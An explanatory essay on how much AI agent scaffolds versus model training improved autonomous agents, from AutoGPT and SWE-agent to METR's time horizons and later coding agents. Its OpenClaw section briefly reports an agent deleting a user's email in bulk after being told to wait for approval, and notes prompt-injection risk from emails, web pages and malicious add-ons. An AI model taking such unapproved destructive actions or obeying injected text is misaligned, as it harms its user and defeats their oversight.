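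DeepSeek's models show how large the difference could be. Without writing out its reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 could not complete even four steps of Sinha and colleagues' adding task in a single reply. R1, the reasoning model based on it, completed over 100. Part of this gain came from letting R1 write out its work, so it doesn't measure the effect of training alone. Chain-of-thought prompts already let GPT-4 write out its work in 2023, and AutoGPT's reply format required it. But GPT-4 lacked training in how to do this well, which was also Herd's first explanation.

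The evidence for this cause is mostly indirect, because nobody outside OpenAI could retrain GPT-4 and run it in the same loop. Its effect is also hard to separate from that of general improvements in models. But it explains more of the observed failures than memory, vision or cost does, because it affects both how often a step goes wrong and how often the agent recovers.

### Which problems could a better scaffold fix?

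From the most to the least fixable without a new model, the causes rank roughly as follows:

1. **Malformed commands.** Ordinary code could detect nearly all of them and request a new reply.
2. **Cost and delay.** A scaffold could send shorter prompts, skip unnecessary helpers and use a cheaper model for simple steps. Larger savings depended on OpenAI's prices.
3. **Short memory.** Checklists, summaries and files could preserve the important facts of a run. Using a very long history well still depended on the model.
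4. **Reading web pages.** Developers could write special tools for particular websites, but an agent that could use any page probably needed a model with vision.
5. **Weak self-correction.** A scaffold could run tests, pass on error messages and block exact repetition. For work without an outside check, such as judging a market report, it could only ask the same unreliable model again.
6. **Lack of training for long tasks.** Prompts could remind GPT-4 to read the manual or change its approach, but they could not give it practice. This needed new training.

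The ranking is a judgement, and the boundary between the fourth and fifth causes is especially uncertain. Herd also noted that the industry had been more enthusiastic about improving models than agents, so some problems that looked like limits of GPT-4 may have lasted because few people worked on them. Programming was the best area for testing this, because a scaffold can run the code and show the model exactly what failed.

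## How much could a better scaffold get out of the same GPT-4?

The cleanest test would leave the GPT-4 of April 2023 unchanged and put better and better scaffolds around it. Nobody did exactly that, and OpenAI made it harder by selling several models under one name. AutoGPT's first users had gpt-4-0314, the original from 14 March 2023. OpenAI trained it further and released the result as gpt-4-0613 in June. In November it released gpt-4-1106-preview, the first GPT-4 Turbo, which METR thought probably had a different base model (the network before OpenAI trains it to be an assistant). When a later scaffold scores higher on a later version, some of the gain may come from the model, so the most useful studies tried several scaffolds on one version.

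### Bug reports from real projects

Much of this evidence relies on *SWE-bench*, a benchmark that Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built from about 90,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) to 12 popular Python projects on GitHub. They kept the pull requests that the project had accepted, that resolved a reported problem and that also changed the project's tests. Then they ran the tests with and without each fix, and kept only the cases in which the fix made at least one failing test pass. That left 2,294 tasks.

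The model or agent gets the text of the issue and the project's code as it stood before the fix. The benchmark then adds the tests and runs them. The attempt succeeds only if the tests that used to fail now pass and the ones that used to pass still do. An average project has about 3,000 files and 438,000 lines of code, but the median fix changes only about 15 lines, within a single function, so much of the difficulty is in finding the right place. Because the full benchmark is expensive to run, many researchers use SWE-bench Lite, a subset of 300 bug fixes that are more self-contained.

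In the first tests, in 2023, the model got one reply instead of a loop. A search program ranked the project's files by the words they shared with the issue, and the scaffold put as many of the top files as would fit into the prompt. The model then had to write a patch, a list of lines to remove and add, without running anything or looking at other files.

GPT-4 did very badly at fixing these bugs. Jimenez and colleagues used gpt-4-32k-0613, with a context window of about 32,000 tokens, and gave it only a quarter of the tasks because of the cost. Only 85 of its 573 patches could be applied to the code, 59 of them after an automatic repair, and a patch that can be applied doesn't necessarily fix the bug.

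The search was partly responsible. With room for 27,000 tokens of code, it found none of the files that needed editing in almost half of the tasks. But GPT-4 still resolved only 3.4% of the issues when the researchers showed it the right files, cut down to the lines that the real fix had changed plus 15 lines on either side. A later revision of the paper adds a score for GPT-4 Turbo, which resolved 1.31% of the full benchmark with ordinary retrieval.

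### Giving the model its own editor

In *SWE-agent*, Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) ran GPT-4 Turbo (gpt-4-1106-preview) in a loop on the same tasks. (John Yang is not the Yang who tested AutoGPT in the online store.) They used the ReAct cycle, which their coauthor Shunyu Yao had introduced, but changed the set of commands. Programmers use editors suited to human eyes and hands, and the team reasoned that a language model needs software designed around its own weaknesses.

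A model working in an ordinary command line has to edit a file by rewriting all of it or by using terse utilities that are awkward for multi-line changes, and neither method shows the result. SWE-agent opened files in a viewer that displayed 100 numbered lines at a time and the number of lines above and below. The model made a change by specifying the first and last lines to replace and the new text, and the viewer then displayed the updated version. Before accepting an edit, the scaffold checked it for errors such as a missing bracket. If it found one, it discarded the edit, showed the model the error and prompted it to try again.

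The search commands looked for file names or text inside files and returned a short summary. If a search had more than 50 results, the scaffold returned none of them and suggested a more specific query. It also shortened the record of the run by keeping only the last five command outputs in full and cutting each older one to a single line. This saved space and kept outdated copies of files out of the prompt.

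Yang and colleagues compared this with a single reply and with a loop that had only the ordinary command line. All the scores below come from the same version of GPT-4 Turbo on the 300 Lite tasks. The costs are averages over the tasks it solved:

| Scaffold | Tasks solved | Cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|
| One reply, with retrieved files | 2.67% (8 tasks) | $0.13 |
| Command line in a loop, no worked example in the prompt | 7.33% (22 tasks) | $0.79 |
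| Command line in a loop, with a worked example | 11.00% (33 tasks) | $1.46 |
| SWE-agent | 18.00% (54 tasks) | $1.67 |

Of the 46 additional tasks solved, 25 came from a plain loop with one worked example. GPT-4 Turbo solved about four times as many tasks when it could look around, run code and try again, so the idea behind AutoGPT did work here. The special interface added the other 21 tasks, or 7 percentage points. The paper's introduction gives a larger gain of 10.7 points because it compares against the command-line agent without the worked example.

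SWE-agent solved 286 tasks on the full benchmark, or 12.47%, more than nine times the 1.31% GPT-4 solved with a single reply. This is probably the closest GPT-4 came to an elicitation jump, a large and sudden gain in what a model can do that comes from a new scaffold rather than new training.

Probably no one could have done the same in April 2023. The standard GPT-4 then had a context window of about 8,000 tokens, and Yang and colleagues ruled out models with windows of that size as too small for the work.

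### Which parts of the interface mattered

To see what each part contributed, the researchers removed or replaced one at a time and ran the Lite tasks again:

| Change to SWE-agent | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| None | 18.0% |
| No worked example in the prompt | 16.3% |
| No search commands | 15.7% |
| Edits accepted without a check for errors | 15.0% |
| All earlier results kept in full | 15.0% |
| Viewer shows 30 lines | 14.3% |
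| Viewer shows the whole file | 12.7% |
| Search shows matches one at a time | 12.0% |
| No edit command | 10.3% |

The edit command mattered most. Its error check addressed the same kind of repetition that METR had seen in GPT-4's failed runs. The smaller effects are hard to rank because a difference of two or three points is only six to nine tasks.

Giving the model more tools or more information sometimes made it do worse. When the search tool showed its matches one at a time, as many text editors do, GPT-4 Turbo did worse than with no search tool. It tended to step through every match until it had used up its budget or its context window. Showing the whole file and keeping the whole history also lowered the score.

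The best interface may also differ from model to model. With retrieval and a single reply, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus solved 3.79% of the full benchmark, almost three times GPT-4 Turbo's score. In SWE-agent, it solved 10.46%, less than GPT-4 Turbo's 12.47%. Yang and colleagues had developed the interface for GPT-4 Turbo, so some of that model's score reflects the fit between the two.

### Why seven out of eight attempts still failed

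The remaining failures mostly came from the code GPT-4 Turbo wrote. Yang and colleagues used GPT-4o to categorize the unsuccessful Lite runs, after checking that it agreed with their own judgement 87% of the time. In 52% of these runs, the agent had produced a fix that didn't work or was too narrow. In another 23.4%, the agent's edits had failed repeatedly. The first kind of failure is difficult to prevent with a better interface, because the agent could use its tools and still submitted a wrong fix.

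Even with the guard, more than half of all runs on the full benchmark included at least one rejected edit. An attempt to edit initially had a 90.5% chance of eventually succeeding, but only a 57.2% chance after one rejection. The error messages were clear and immediate, so this drop is some of the most direct evidence that GPT-4 Turbo recovered poorly from its own mistakes.

The researchers concluded that a bigger budget was unlikely to raise the score substantially either. They stopped every run at $4, and 93% of the successful runs finished before reaching that limit. Successful runs had a median of 12 steps and cost $1.21, whereas unsuccessful ones averaged 21 steps and $2.52. With the failures included, each correct fix on the full benchmark cost very roughly $19, which is still cheap compared with a programmer's wages.

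### Taking the decisions away from the model

In *Agentless*, Xia, Deng and colleagues (2024) asked whether fixing bugs required an autonomous agent. They argued that an agent that chooses every step may misuse a complicated tool, explore uselessly, or accept misleading information and build on it. People also have trouble finding the decision that ruined a run of 30 or 40 steps.

Agentless therefore uses a fixed procedure, and the model only fills in the answers:

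1. The scaffold shows the model a tree of the project's file names and asks which files probably need changing. A similarity search adds some more.
2. It shows the model an outline of those files, with the names of their functions but not the code inside, and asks where to look. Then it shows the full code of those places and asks for the exact lines to edit.
3. The model writes several alternative patches.
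4. The model also writes tests meant to reproduce the bug. The scaffold runs them on the original code to see whether they do, then uses the best one, together with the project's existing tests, to choose a patch.

In Agentless, the model never decides what happens next. Agentless solved 96 of the 300 SWE-bench Lite tasks, or 32%, at a cost of $0.70 per task. Xia and colleagues reported that no open-source agent had scored higher at the time. SWE-agent scored 18%, but with a different model, so the gap does not measure the scaffold alone. OpenAI adopted Agentless to present the coding abilities of GPT-4o and o1, both newer than GPT-4 Turbo.

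Even so, the result fits poorly with the 2023 expectation. AutoGPT's appeal was that GPT-4 would direct itself, but here a group got a leading score by setting the steps for the model. The procedure works because fixing a bug usually has the same few stages, which a programmer can write down in advance. Somebody who asked AutoGPT to research a market or start a business had no such list to give it.

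Xia and colleagues also read through the Lite tasks and found some defective. In 4.3% of the tasks, the issue already contained the exact fix. Another 10% lacked information the agent needed, and 5% suggested a wrong solution. Up to 13 of SWE-agent's 54 successes could have come from tasks that gave the answer away, and several dozen of its failures from tasks that were hardly fair. Neither problem changes the overall conclusion much.

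### How much is just trying again?

An elaborate scaffold usually calls the model many times, and part of its advantage may come from the number of attempts. *AI Agents That Matter* (2024) tests this on HumanEval, the 164 short Python problems on which Reflexion had scored 91%. One of its baselines, called "warming", has no written reflections or team of helpers. It asks GPT-4 again when its program fails the example tests, with a little more randomness each time. Over five runs, it solved an average of 93.2% of the problems, at a cost of $2.45 per run, or about one and a half cents per problem.

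The two-point lead over Reflexion is not important in itself, because the two scores may come from different versions of GPT-4. But a researcher who reports a gain from an elaborate agent should first show that spending the same money on retries would not have produced the same gain. Reflexion's original comparison was with a single answer from GPT-4. The SWE-agent table has a similar weakness, because it compares a one-reply baseline that cost $0.13 per solved task with SWE-agent, which cost $1.67. But retrying would have been difficult there, because the model did not have the tests that decide whether a fix is correct.

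Some of the largest gains claimed for scaffolds depend on the same condition. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) measured such gains by how much more computing power a developer would have needed in training to get the same improvement. By this measure, Language Agent Tree Search, a scaffold that explores several lines of action and returns to the promising ones, matched the gain from about ten times the training compute. But like Reflexion, it assumes that the agent can submit an answer, learn how it did and submit another. METR wanted to include methods of this kind in a comparison of its own, but they did not fit its tasks, which allowed only one submission.

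### Further training against better scaffolding

METR's comparison (2024) came closest to a controlled experiment on GPT-4. METR wanted to know how far a model's abilities might rise after a safety test if someone put modest extra work into improving the model. It compared the gains from OpenAI's further training of the GPT-4 base model with the gains from its own year of work on scaffolds.

METR tested its agents on 195 tasks that it had not used while developing them. They included repairing a misconfigured server, building a small web service, answering some of the easier GAIA questions and estimating unfamiliar quantities. Questions of various kinds made up about three-fifths of the total weight. Each agent could use up to 500,000 tokens per task, at least ten times what an efficient solution was expected to need, and success rates levelled off before that limit.

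The simplest scaffold had a short prompt and two tools, one for typed commands and one for Python. In it, gpt-4-base, the model before OpenAI's later training, completed 5% of the tasks (±2 points), and the June 2023 version, gpt-4-0613, completed 30% (±6). METR put the difference at 26 points before rounding, about as large as the gain from replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in its best scaffold.

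METR then kept gpt-4-0613 and improved the scaffold. It switched to OpenAI's own format for tool calls, added tools for browsing, editing files, viewing images and structured reasoning, and reworked the prompts. In the final version, GPT-4 proposed eight actions at each step, and a second model chose among them. The success rate rose from 30% to 38%, again with a margin of 6 points. The 8-point gain was not statistically significant, and the true gain could be somewhat larger or almost zero. Scaffolding was also not the only change, because METR had trained the second model, a modified copy of GPT-4, on 8,947 human ratings of actions.

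METR tentatively concluded that it is not easy to raise a model's abilities dramatically once its developer has trained it competently to follow instructions and act. It cautioned that the gains it measured could be too high or too low. Its staff had spent only a day or two on prompts for gpt-4-base, so the 5% is probably too low and the benefit of training too high. For some groups of tasks, METR had also first checked that an agent based on GPT-4 Turbo could solve at least one, which may have exaggerated the differences between agents. But the possible gains could also be larger than those measured, because METR had only limited means of training GPT-4 and left several obvious techniques untried. It expected that substantial room for improvement remained.

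METR also tested AutoGPT, adapting a release from August 2023 to its own system, along with a ReAct agent built with LangChain. Both did noticeably worse than METR's simplest scaffold with the same model. The adaptation itself could have hurt AutoGPT. The ReAct agent performed very poorly until METR added code to cut off very long outputs and stop commands that never finished. METR's explanation was that slightly different prompts or scaffolding can easily make an agent worse by accident.

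### Large ratios from a low start

These results show that AutoGPT's defenders had a point. The early scaffolds were poor, so anyone who judged GPT-4 by AutoGPT alone underestimated it. Some of the scaffolds' faults were easy to fix. Two well-made tools worked better than AutoGPT's long menu of commands, and a well-designed code editor made GPT-4 Turbo much better at repairing software.

But AutoGPT already had a loop, so the gain from a better scaffold is best estimated by comparing one loop with another. SWE-agent improved on a plain loop by a factor of 1.6, and METR's best loop improved on its simplest by about 1.3. SWE-agent also solved almost seven times as many Lite tasks as GPT-4 Turbo did in a single reply, but that ratio includes the gain from having a loop at all. Moving from AutoGPT to a competent plain loop would add something to the loop-to-loop gains, but METR did not publish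 how much.

Improvements also look larger as ratios when the starting success rate is near zero. With SWE-agent, the success rate on the Lite tasks rose from 2.67% to 18%, while the failure rate fell from 97% to 82%. The failure rate matters more for long projects, where errors multiply. A software maintainer who sent SWE-agent eight issues from the full benchmark could expect one correct fix and would still have to find out which one it was. The tasks were also mostly small repairs, in a field where the agent could run the code and see error messages.

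The same agent did very well on smaller problems. SWE-agent with GPT-4 Turbo solved 87.7% of the Python problems in HumanEvalFix, a set of short debugging exercises. In another group's earlier test, GPT-4 without the loop had solved 47%. The scaffold could bring GPT-4 Turbo close to a perfect score when the whole problem fitted on a page, but not when the bug was somewhere in 438,000 lines of code.

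The model seems to have set the limit on an agent's performance, while the scaffold affected how close the agent came to it. The wrong fixes in SWE-agent's failed runs support this, as does METR's study, in which training added 26 points and scaffolding added 8. This evidence isn't conclusive, because it all came from small groups over a year or so. Nobody put years of engineering into a scaffold for gpt-4-0314, and the scores don't show what an untried method could have achieved.

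Research on newer models has not settled how much scaffolds matter. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues analysed results for 18 models on several agent benchmarks and found that, at a given price, the choice of scaffold explained more of the variation in accuracy than the model did. In the strongest cases, a specialised scaffold matched the accuracy of a general one at about a hundredth of the cost. But their baseline was a single general-purpose scaffold, and on GAIA the same change of scaffold helped some models and hurt others. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found no advantage for two heavily engineered commercial scaffolds over METR's own default ones. Both findings could be true if bad scaffolds do much worse than good ones, but good ones differ little from each other. That would also fit AutoGPT's poor results against METR's simplest agent.

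### The experiment is now hard to repeat

Outsiders can no longer test the remaining possibilities. According to *Deprecations*, OpenAI's list of retired models, the company shut down gpt-4-0314, the original model behind AutoGPT, on 26 March 2026. It removed gpt-4-1106-preview, the version used in SWE-agent, from the API the same day. OpenAI's later notices gave gpt-4-1106-preview a second shutdown date in October, but a developer replied in the forum thread *Deprecation notice* that it had already gone. The same developer's list gives June 2025 as the shutdown date for gpt-4-32k-0613, which Jimenez and colleagues had tested.

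That left the last release of GPT-4 Turbo and gpt-4-0613, the version in METR's study. OpenAI scheduled both to shut down on 23 October 2026. By 18 November, neither was on its list of upcoming shutdowns, so OpenAI presumably kept to that date, although the list does not record past shutdowns.

A shutdown closes the standard API but does not necessarily destroy the model. OpenAI says some developers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity for a retired model, and OpenAI could run the tests itself if it has kept the weights. But a hobbyist with a new idea for AutoGPT's loop can only try it on a newer model, and success there would not show what GPT-4 could have done.

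## When did autonomous loops begin to work, and what had changed?

Loops became useful to paying customers in the second half of 2024, first in programming. Timothy B. Lee's *Reinforcement learning, explained with a minimum of math and jargon* (Understanding AI, 2025) gives the example of StackBlitz, which tried in early 2024 to build a service that would turn a single request into a working app. The models made too many coding mistakes. In the middle of that year, StackBlitz's developers tested a newer generation of models and decided that the product, which they called Bolt.new, was now possible. Within a year, other companies were selling agents that edited existing programs, operated a computer with a virtual mouse, or searched the web for five to ten minutes and wrote a report. The research agents did roughly the job that AutoGPT's users had most often praised it for.

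The StackBlitz story comes from the company's chief executive, and his engineers had presumably also learned something in those months. Tests that keep the scaffold simple and replace the model give better evidence.

### Time horizons after GPT-4

METR's time horizon, the length of task that an agent completes half the time, covers the longest period. METR (2026) gives these values, all from one set of tasks:

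| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | November 2023 | 3.6 minutes | 1.6 to 7.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 minutes | 74 to 201 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 |

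GPT-5's time horizon was about 60 times GPT-4's. METR later estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. In May 2026, METR added a result for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. It gave only a lower bound, "at least 16 hours", because its tasks cannot reliably measure longer horizons, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR had added no newer model by early September.

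The figures for recent models are rough. Of METR's 228 tasks, only 31 take a person eight hours or more, and METR timed people on five of those and estimated the times for the rest. In March 2026 it also corrected a statistical mistake, and the correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The table shows the uncorrected values from January. Even 20% lower, GPT-5's horizon would be 171 minutes, nearly 50 times GPT-4's.

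A 12-hour horizon means that an agent is expected to succeed about half the time on tasks that take a person 12 hours. METR's agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The chance of success varies between tasks of similar length. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who knew which tasks were in the reliable third could hand them over without much worry, but nobody has a good way to tell in advance.

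METR did not keep the scaffold completely constant. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reports in *METR Time Horizons* that METR ran most of the earlier models in one in-house scaffold, altered it slightly for o1, and moved to different testing software for the 2026 figures. To see how much the move mattered, METR reran five models on the old tasks. GPT-4o's horizon fell from 9.2 minutes to 6.0 and o3's from 94 to 78, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164. GPT-4o and o3 did seem to do better in the old setup, since their scores differed by more than chance would explain. But the largest of these changes is about a third, far smaller than a 60-fold difference between models.

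### A hundred lines of code

Software repair gives an even plainer comparison. In July 2025 the team that had built SWE-bench and SWE-agent released mini-SWE-agent, whose core is about 100 lines of code. In its announcement, the team said that agents had become complicated because developers had to work around the models' recurring mistakes (SWE-bench, 2025). Early models reran failed commands unchanged, and when a command printed nothing, they acted as if it had never run. The team wanted to know how many of those workarounds newer models still needed.

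The answer was very little. The SWE-bench (2025) team printed the whole core in a later post on GPT-5, and it works like this:

1. The scaffold sends the model the bug report and asks for some reasoning and exactly one command for the computer's command line.
2. It runs the command and adds the output to the conversation. If the output is 10,000 characters or longer, it keeps only the first and last 5,000.
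3. It sends the whole conversation back and asks for the next command. If a reply contains no command or more than one, the scaffold asks for a reply in the correct format.
4. The run ends when the model issues a fixed phrase to submit its work, or when it reaches 250 steps or $3.

This scaffold is cruder than AutoGPT. It has no vector memory, task list, helper agent or required self-criticism, and it gives the model one tool where AutoGPT offered twenty. The famous hundred lines are only the loop, though, since Simon Willison (2026), in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, puts the whole package at about 9,000 lines. The prompt also contains some of a programmer's know-how, recommending that the model reproduce the bug before fixing it and test unusual cases afterwards.

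GPT-4 Turbo had already been run in a similar loop. It solved 33 of the 300 tasks in SWE-bench Lite with an ordinary command line and a worked example, and 54 with SWE-agent's special editor. *Self-Programmed Execution for Language-Model Agents* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 solved 168 of the same 300 in mini-SWE-agent. A carefully designed interface had added 21 tasks to the plain loop's total two years earlier, while a newer model added 135. GPT-5.4 solved 171 tasks in the paper's own experimental scaffold and 172 in Codex CLI, OpenAI's commercial coding agent. Neither result differs meaningfully from mini-SWE-agent's.

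The longest series of results uses SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that human reviewers checked. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, from a company that tests models, lists more than 80 models in mini-SWE-agent, including these:

| Model | All 500 tasks | The 42 tasks that take a person 1 to 4 hours | Average cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.4% | 14% | $0.35 |
| GPT-5 | 69.0% | 26% | $0.27 |
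| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.4% | 40% | $1.05 |
| GPT-5.5 | 82.6% | 50% | $1.36 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 88.6% | 74% | $1.92 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.0% | 90% | $1.29 |

The change was clearest on the longer tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 could already fix most of the quick bugs, but they usually failed at work that would take a programmer an afternoon. Claude Opus 5 did nearly as well on those tasks as on the short ones. By September 2026 Vals AI had stopped testing new models on the benchmark because scores could hardly go higher.

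### How far to trust those scores

A score of 97% on this benchmark probably overstates how many tasks an agent solved correctly. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, wrote stricter tests for half of the tasks and ran them on 11,041 fixes by the 30 highest-ranked agents of the time, all of which had passed the original tests. About one in five failed, and the top agent's score dropped from 78.8% to 62.2%. In one task, a program had to send a password to a database as text. The original tests tried only text passwords, so 25 fixes passed even though they would break on a password stored as a number.

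OpenAI also found the opposite fault: tests that reject correct solutions. Its February 2026 audit looked at 138 tasks that models often failed, and at least 82 of them (59.4%), or about 16% of the benchmark, had such tests. A programmer who had never seen the accepted fix could write a good one and still fail many of these tasks, while a model that remembered the fix from its training data would pass. The audit found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, so memory is one plausible reason scores went so far above 84%. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

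None of this reverses the trend. If a fifth of Claude Opus 5's successes were false, it would still have solved about 78% of the tasks. GPT-4o solved 23.2% with SWE-agent's better tools, and that figure has no such deduction. METR's horizons also rose steeply over the same period, and METR keeps many of its tasks private, so models are less likely to have memorised the answers. The size of the most recent gains is much less certain, because newer models are more likely to have been trained on the public solutions.

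### Ralph and OpenClaw

Two projects came close to repeating what people had tried to do with AutoGPT. In July 2025 the Australian programmer Geoffrey Huntley published a method he named Ralph, after a slow but persistent boy in *The Simpsons*. Its core is one line of script that runs a coding agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, on a prompt from a file and restarts it with the same prompt as soon as it stops. Every run begins with an empty context window. The agent reads the project's files and a to-do list updated by earlier runs, picks one item, does the work and runs the tests.

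Huntley's Ralph loop is AutoGPT's continuous mode with almost everything removed. The user gives it a goal and doesn't approve individual steps, and files on disk replace the vector memory. The scaffold inside each run is much better than AutoGPT's, though, because Claude Code is itself a loop with well-made tools, and programming produces error messages, which market research doesn't. Huntley used Ralph to create a new programming language. He recommended it only for new projects, not existing code, and expected it to get them about 90% of the way done. The evidence for Ralph consists of anecdotes like this one, and people are more likely to share successes than failures.

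OpenClaw was closer to AutoGPT in popularity. The Austrian developer Peter Steinberger released it under another name in November 2025. It caught on in late January 2026 and passed 100,000 GitHub stars within days. OpenClaw runs on the user's own computer and connects a language model to email, calendars, files and a web browser. The user gives it instructions through a messaging app such as WhatsApp or Telegram. The scaffold also calls the model at regular intervals, so it can act without waiting for a new message. Many users got more from it than most people ever got from AutoGPT. They had it sort their email, manage their appointments and fill in forms.

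OpenClaw's failures were also more serious, because it could do more. An agent that reads email and web pages may mistake a stranger's text for its user's instructions, and outsiders soon uploaded malicious add-ons to OpenClaw's public directory. It could also go wrong without an attacker. In February 2026 a safety researcher at Meta reported that her agent had started deleting her email in bulk, although she had told it to suggest changes and wait for approval. She had to run to the computer to stop it. She said the history had grown too long, so the scaffold had replaced it with a summary that left out her instruction. AutoGPT had a similar problem, but its agents had seldom got far enough for it to matter.

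### Training on whole tasks

Lee attributes the change to AI companies moving from training models mostly by imitation to training them much more by trial and error. He illustrates the weakness of imitation with an experiment that Stephane Ross began around 2009 at Carnegie Mellon University. Ross played a cartoon racing game and trained a neural network to press the buttons he had pressed. The network drove well for a few seconds, then drifted to the side and fell off the track. Ross played well and stayed near the middle of the road, so his recordings contained hardly any examples of getting back to it. Once the network had drifted a little, it was in a situation that was rare in its training data, and it made a worse mistake.

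Lee thinks something similar happened to AutoGPT and BabyAGI. GPT-4's training text contained few examples of recovering from mistakes, so every mistake took it further from the situations in that text. This fits the failed runs METR examined, in which GPT-4's most common fault was repeating an action that had already failed.

Ross solved his problem by letting the network drive while he pressed the correct buttons, which gave it examples of how to recover from its own mistakes. That does not work for language models because they can go wrong in far too many ways for people to correct. Reinforcement learning replaces the person with an automatic check, so a model can learn from millions of attempts wherever a program can verify the answer. Mathematics and programming were the obvious subjects to start with. Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2025), described this training as a major new stage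 in building a model and wrote that models learned by themselves to break problems into steps and to go back and forth between strategies.

The method can only strengthen a model's successful attempts, so weak models can't learn much from hard tasks. Training teaches the model to reason for longer, which lets it solve some harder problems, and those can then become training material.

Lee's account slightly simplifies GPT-4's training. OpenAI had used reinforcement learning on it too, but that training rewarded answers that human raters would like and had little to do with whether a fifty-step task succeeded. Learning to reason is apparently not enough to make a model an agent either. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 solved none of 50 software tasks in SWE-agent, while a version of DeepSeek-V3, which does not reason at length, solved 12. R1's runs cost only $4.16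 in total, so most of them probably broke down early, perhaps because R1 handled the command format badly. Later models were trained to use tools as well as to reason.

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* gives a similar explanation, attributing the longer horizons mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use. The SWE-bench team likewise credits the large sums companies spent on making their models good agents. But there has been no controlled experiment. Companies say little about how they train their best models, and each generation also differs from the last in size and data, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the gain came from reinforcement learning alone.

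### Longer windows, vision and lower prices

Longer context windows were not enough on their own to make autonomous loops work. GPT-4 Turbo had a far larger window than the original GPT-4, but METR's time horizon estimates for the two are almost identical. The intervals around those estimates are wide enough to allow for a modest improvement, but not for one close to the growth that came later.

Longer context windows still mattered once models could use them. Mini-SWE-agent keeps the whole conversation and has no retrieval step, which works only if the conversation fits in the window. A single output at the 10,000-character limit takes about 2,500 tokens, so three of them would nearly have filled the original GPT-4's window. Long windows let developers drop much of the memory system that AutoGPT had needed.

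Vision made agents more useful on websites, where GPT-4 had struggled with text versions of pages. In 2026, OpenAI reported that its model GPT-5.6 Sol had finished the video game *Pokémon FireRed* using only screenshots. But vision explains little of the progress on METR's tasks or in software repair, which are mostly text.

The best models became cheaper, but the price of a given level of ability fell much faster. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's leading model of September 2026, costs $10 per million prompt tokens and $50 per million reply tokens, according to Willison, compared with $30 and $60 for GPT-4 at launch. The fifty-step AutoGPT run that once cost $10.50 would cost $4.25 at those rates, not counting any extra tokens Astra uses for reasoning. On coding tasks, SWE-agent with GPT-4 Turbo spent $1.67 on each SWE-bench Lite task it solved, and it failed most of the tasks. GPT-5.6 Luna, one of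 OpenAI's cheaper models, solved 93% of SWE-bench Verified for an average of four cents per task in Vals AI's tests. Lower prices made it practical to leave an agent running all night or to train it on millions of attempts.

### One model, two scores

It would be easy to conclude from mini-SWE-agent that scaffolds no longer matter. Some of the evidence supports this. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, collects scores on SWE-bench Verified for the same models in different scaffolds:

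| Model | Lowest score listed | Highest score listed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 23.2% (SWE-agent) | 38.8% (Agentless) | 15.6 points |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 52.8% (mini-SWE-agent) | 63.7% (Anthropic's own) | 10.9 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.9% (mini-SWE-agent) | 72.7% (Anthropic's own) | 7.8 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.2% (mini-SWE-agent) | 76.2% (Google's own) | 2.0 points |

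The difference shrinks as the models improve. Vals AI found that two models did worse in richer scaffolds. GPT-5.5 solved 82.6% of tasks in mini-SWE-agent and 76.4% in OpenAI's Codex, while Claude Opus 4.8 solved 88.6% in mini-SWE-agent and 85.8% in Claude Code. But when models already solve most of a benchmark, any scaffold has little room to show an advantage, and companies choose which of their own results to publish.

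A bad scaffold can still make a good model perform poorly. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, GPT-5 solved 23 of 50 software tasks in SWE-agent and only 6 in a general-purpose scaffold. Epoch AI saw scores rise significantly in February 2026 when it upgraded its scaffold, test environments and token limits together. Switching between models during a task may also help. When the SWE-bench (2025) team had mini-SWE-agent choose randomly between GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 at each step, it solved more tasks than with either model alone.

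The choice of scaffold made a large difference on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small turn-based games without instructions. The player has to work out the rules and the aim by trial and error, and people can solve all of the games. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026 by ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, reports that Astra scored 62.7% in one scaffold and 99.9% in another. The higher score cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the lower one.

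The scaffolds differ mainly in what they preserve between moves. ARC Prize's Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, keeps only the notes that a model writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It keeps the private reasoning that Astra produces before each move, and it condenses the older parts of the conversation when the conversation gets too long (compaction).

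Two months earlier, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had argued for these features. The company's engineers noticed that GPT-5.6 Sol was thinking for a long time before every move and learning little from one move to the next. The official harness discarded the model's reasoning after each action, so the model had to interpret the game afresh every time. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, as AutoGPT had done with its much shorter history. With the reasoning preserved and compaction switched on, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much text. OpenAI benefits from higher scores, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra later showed the same effect.

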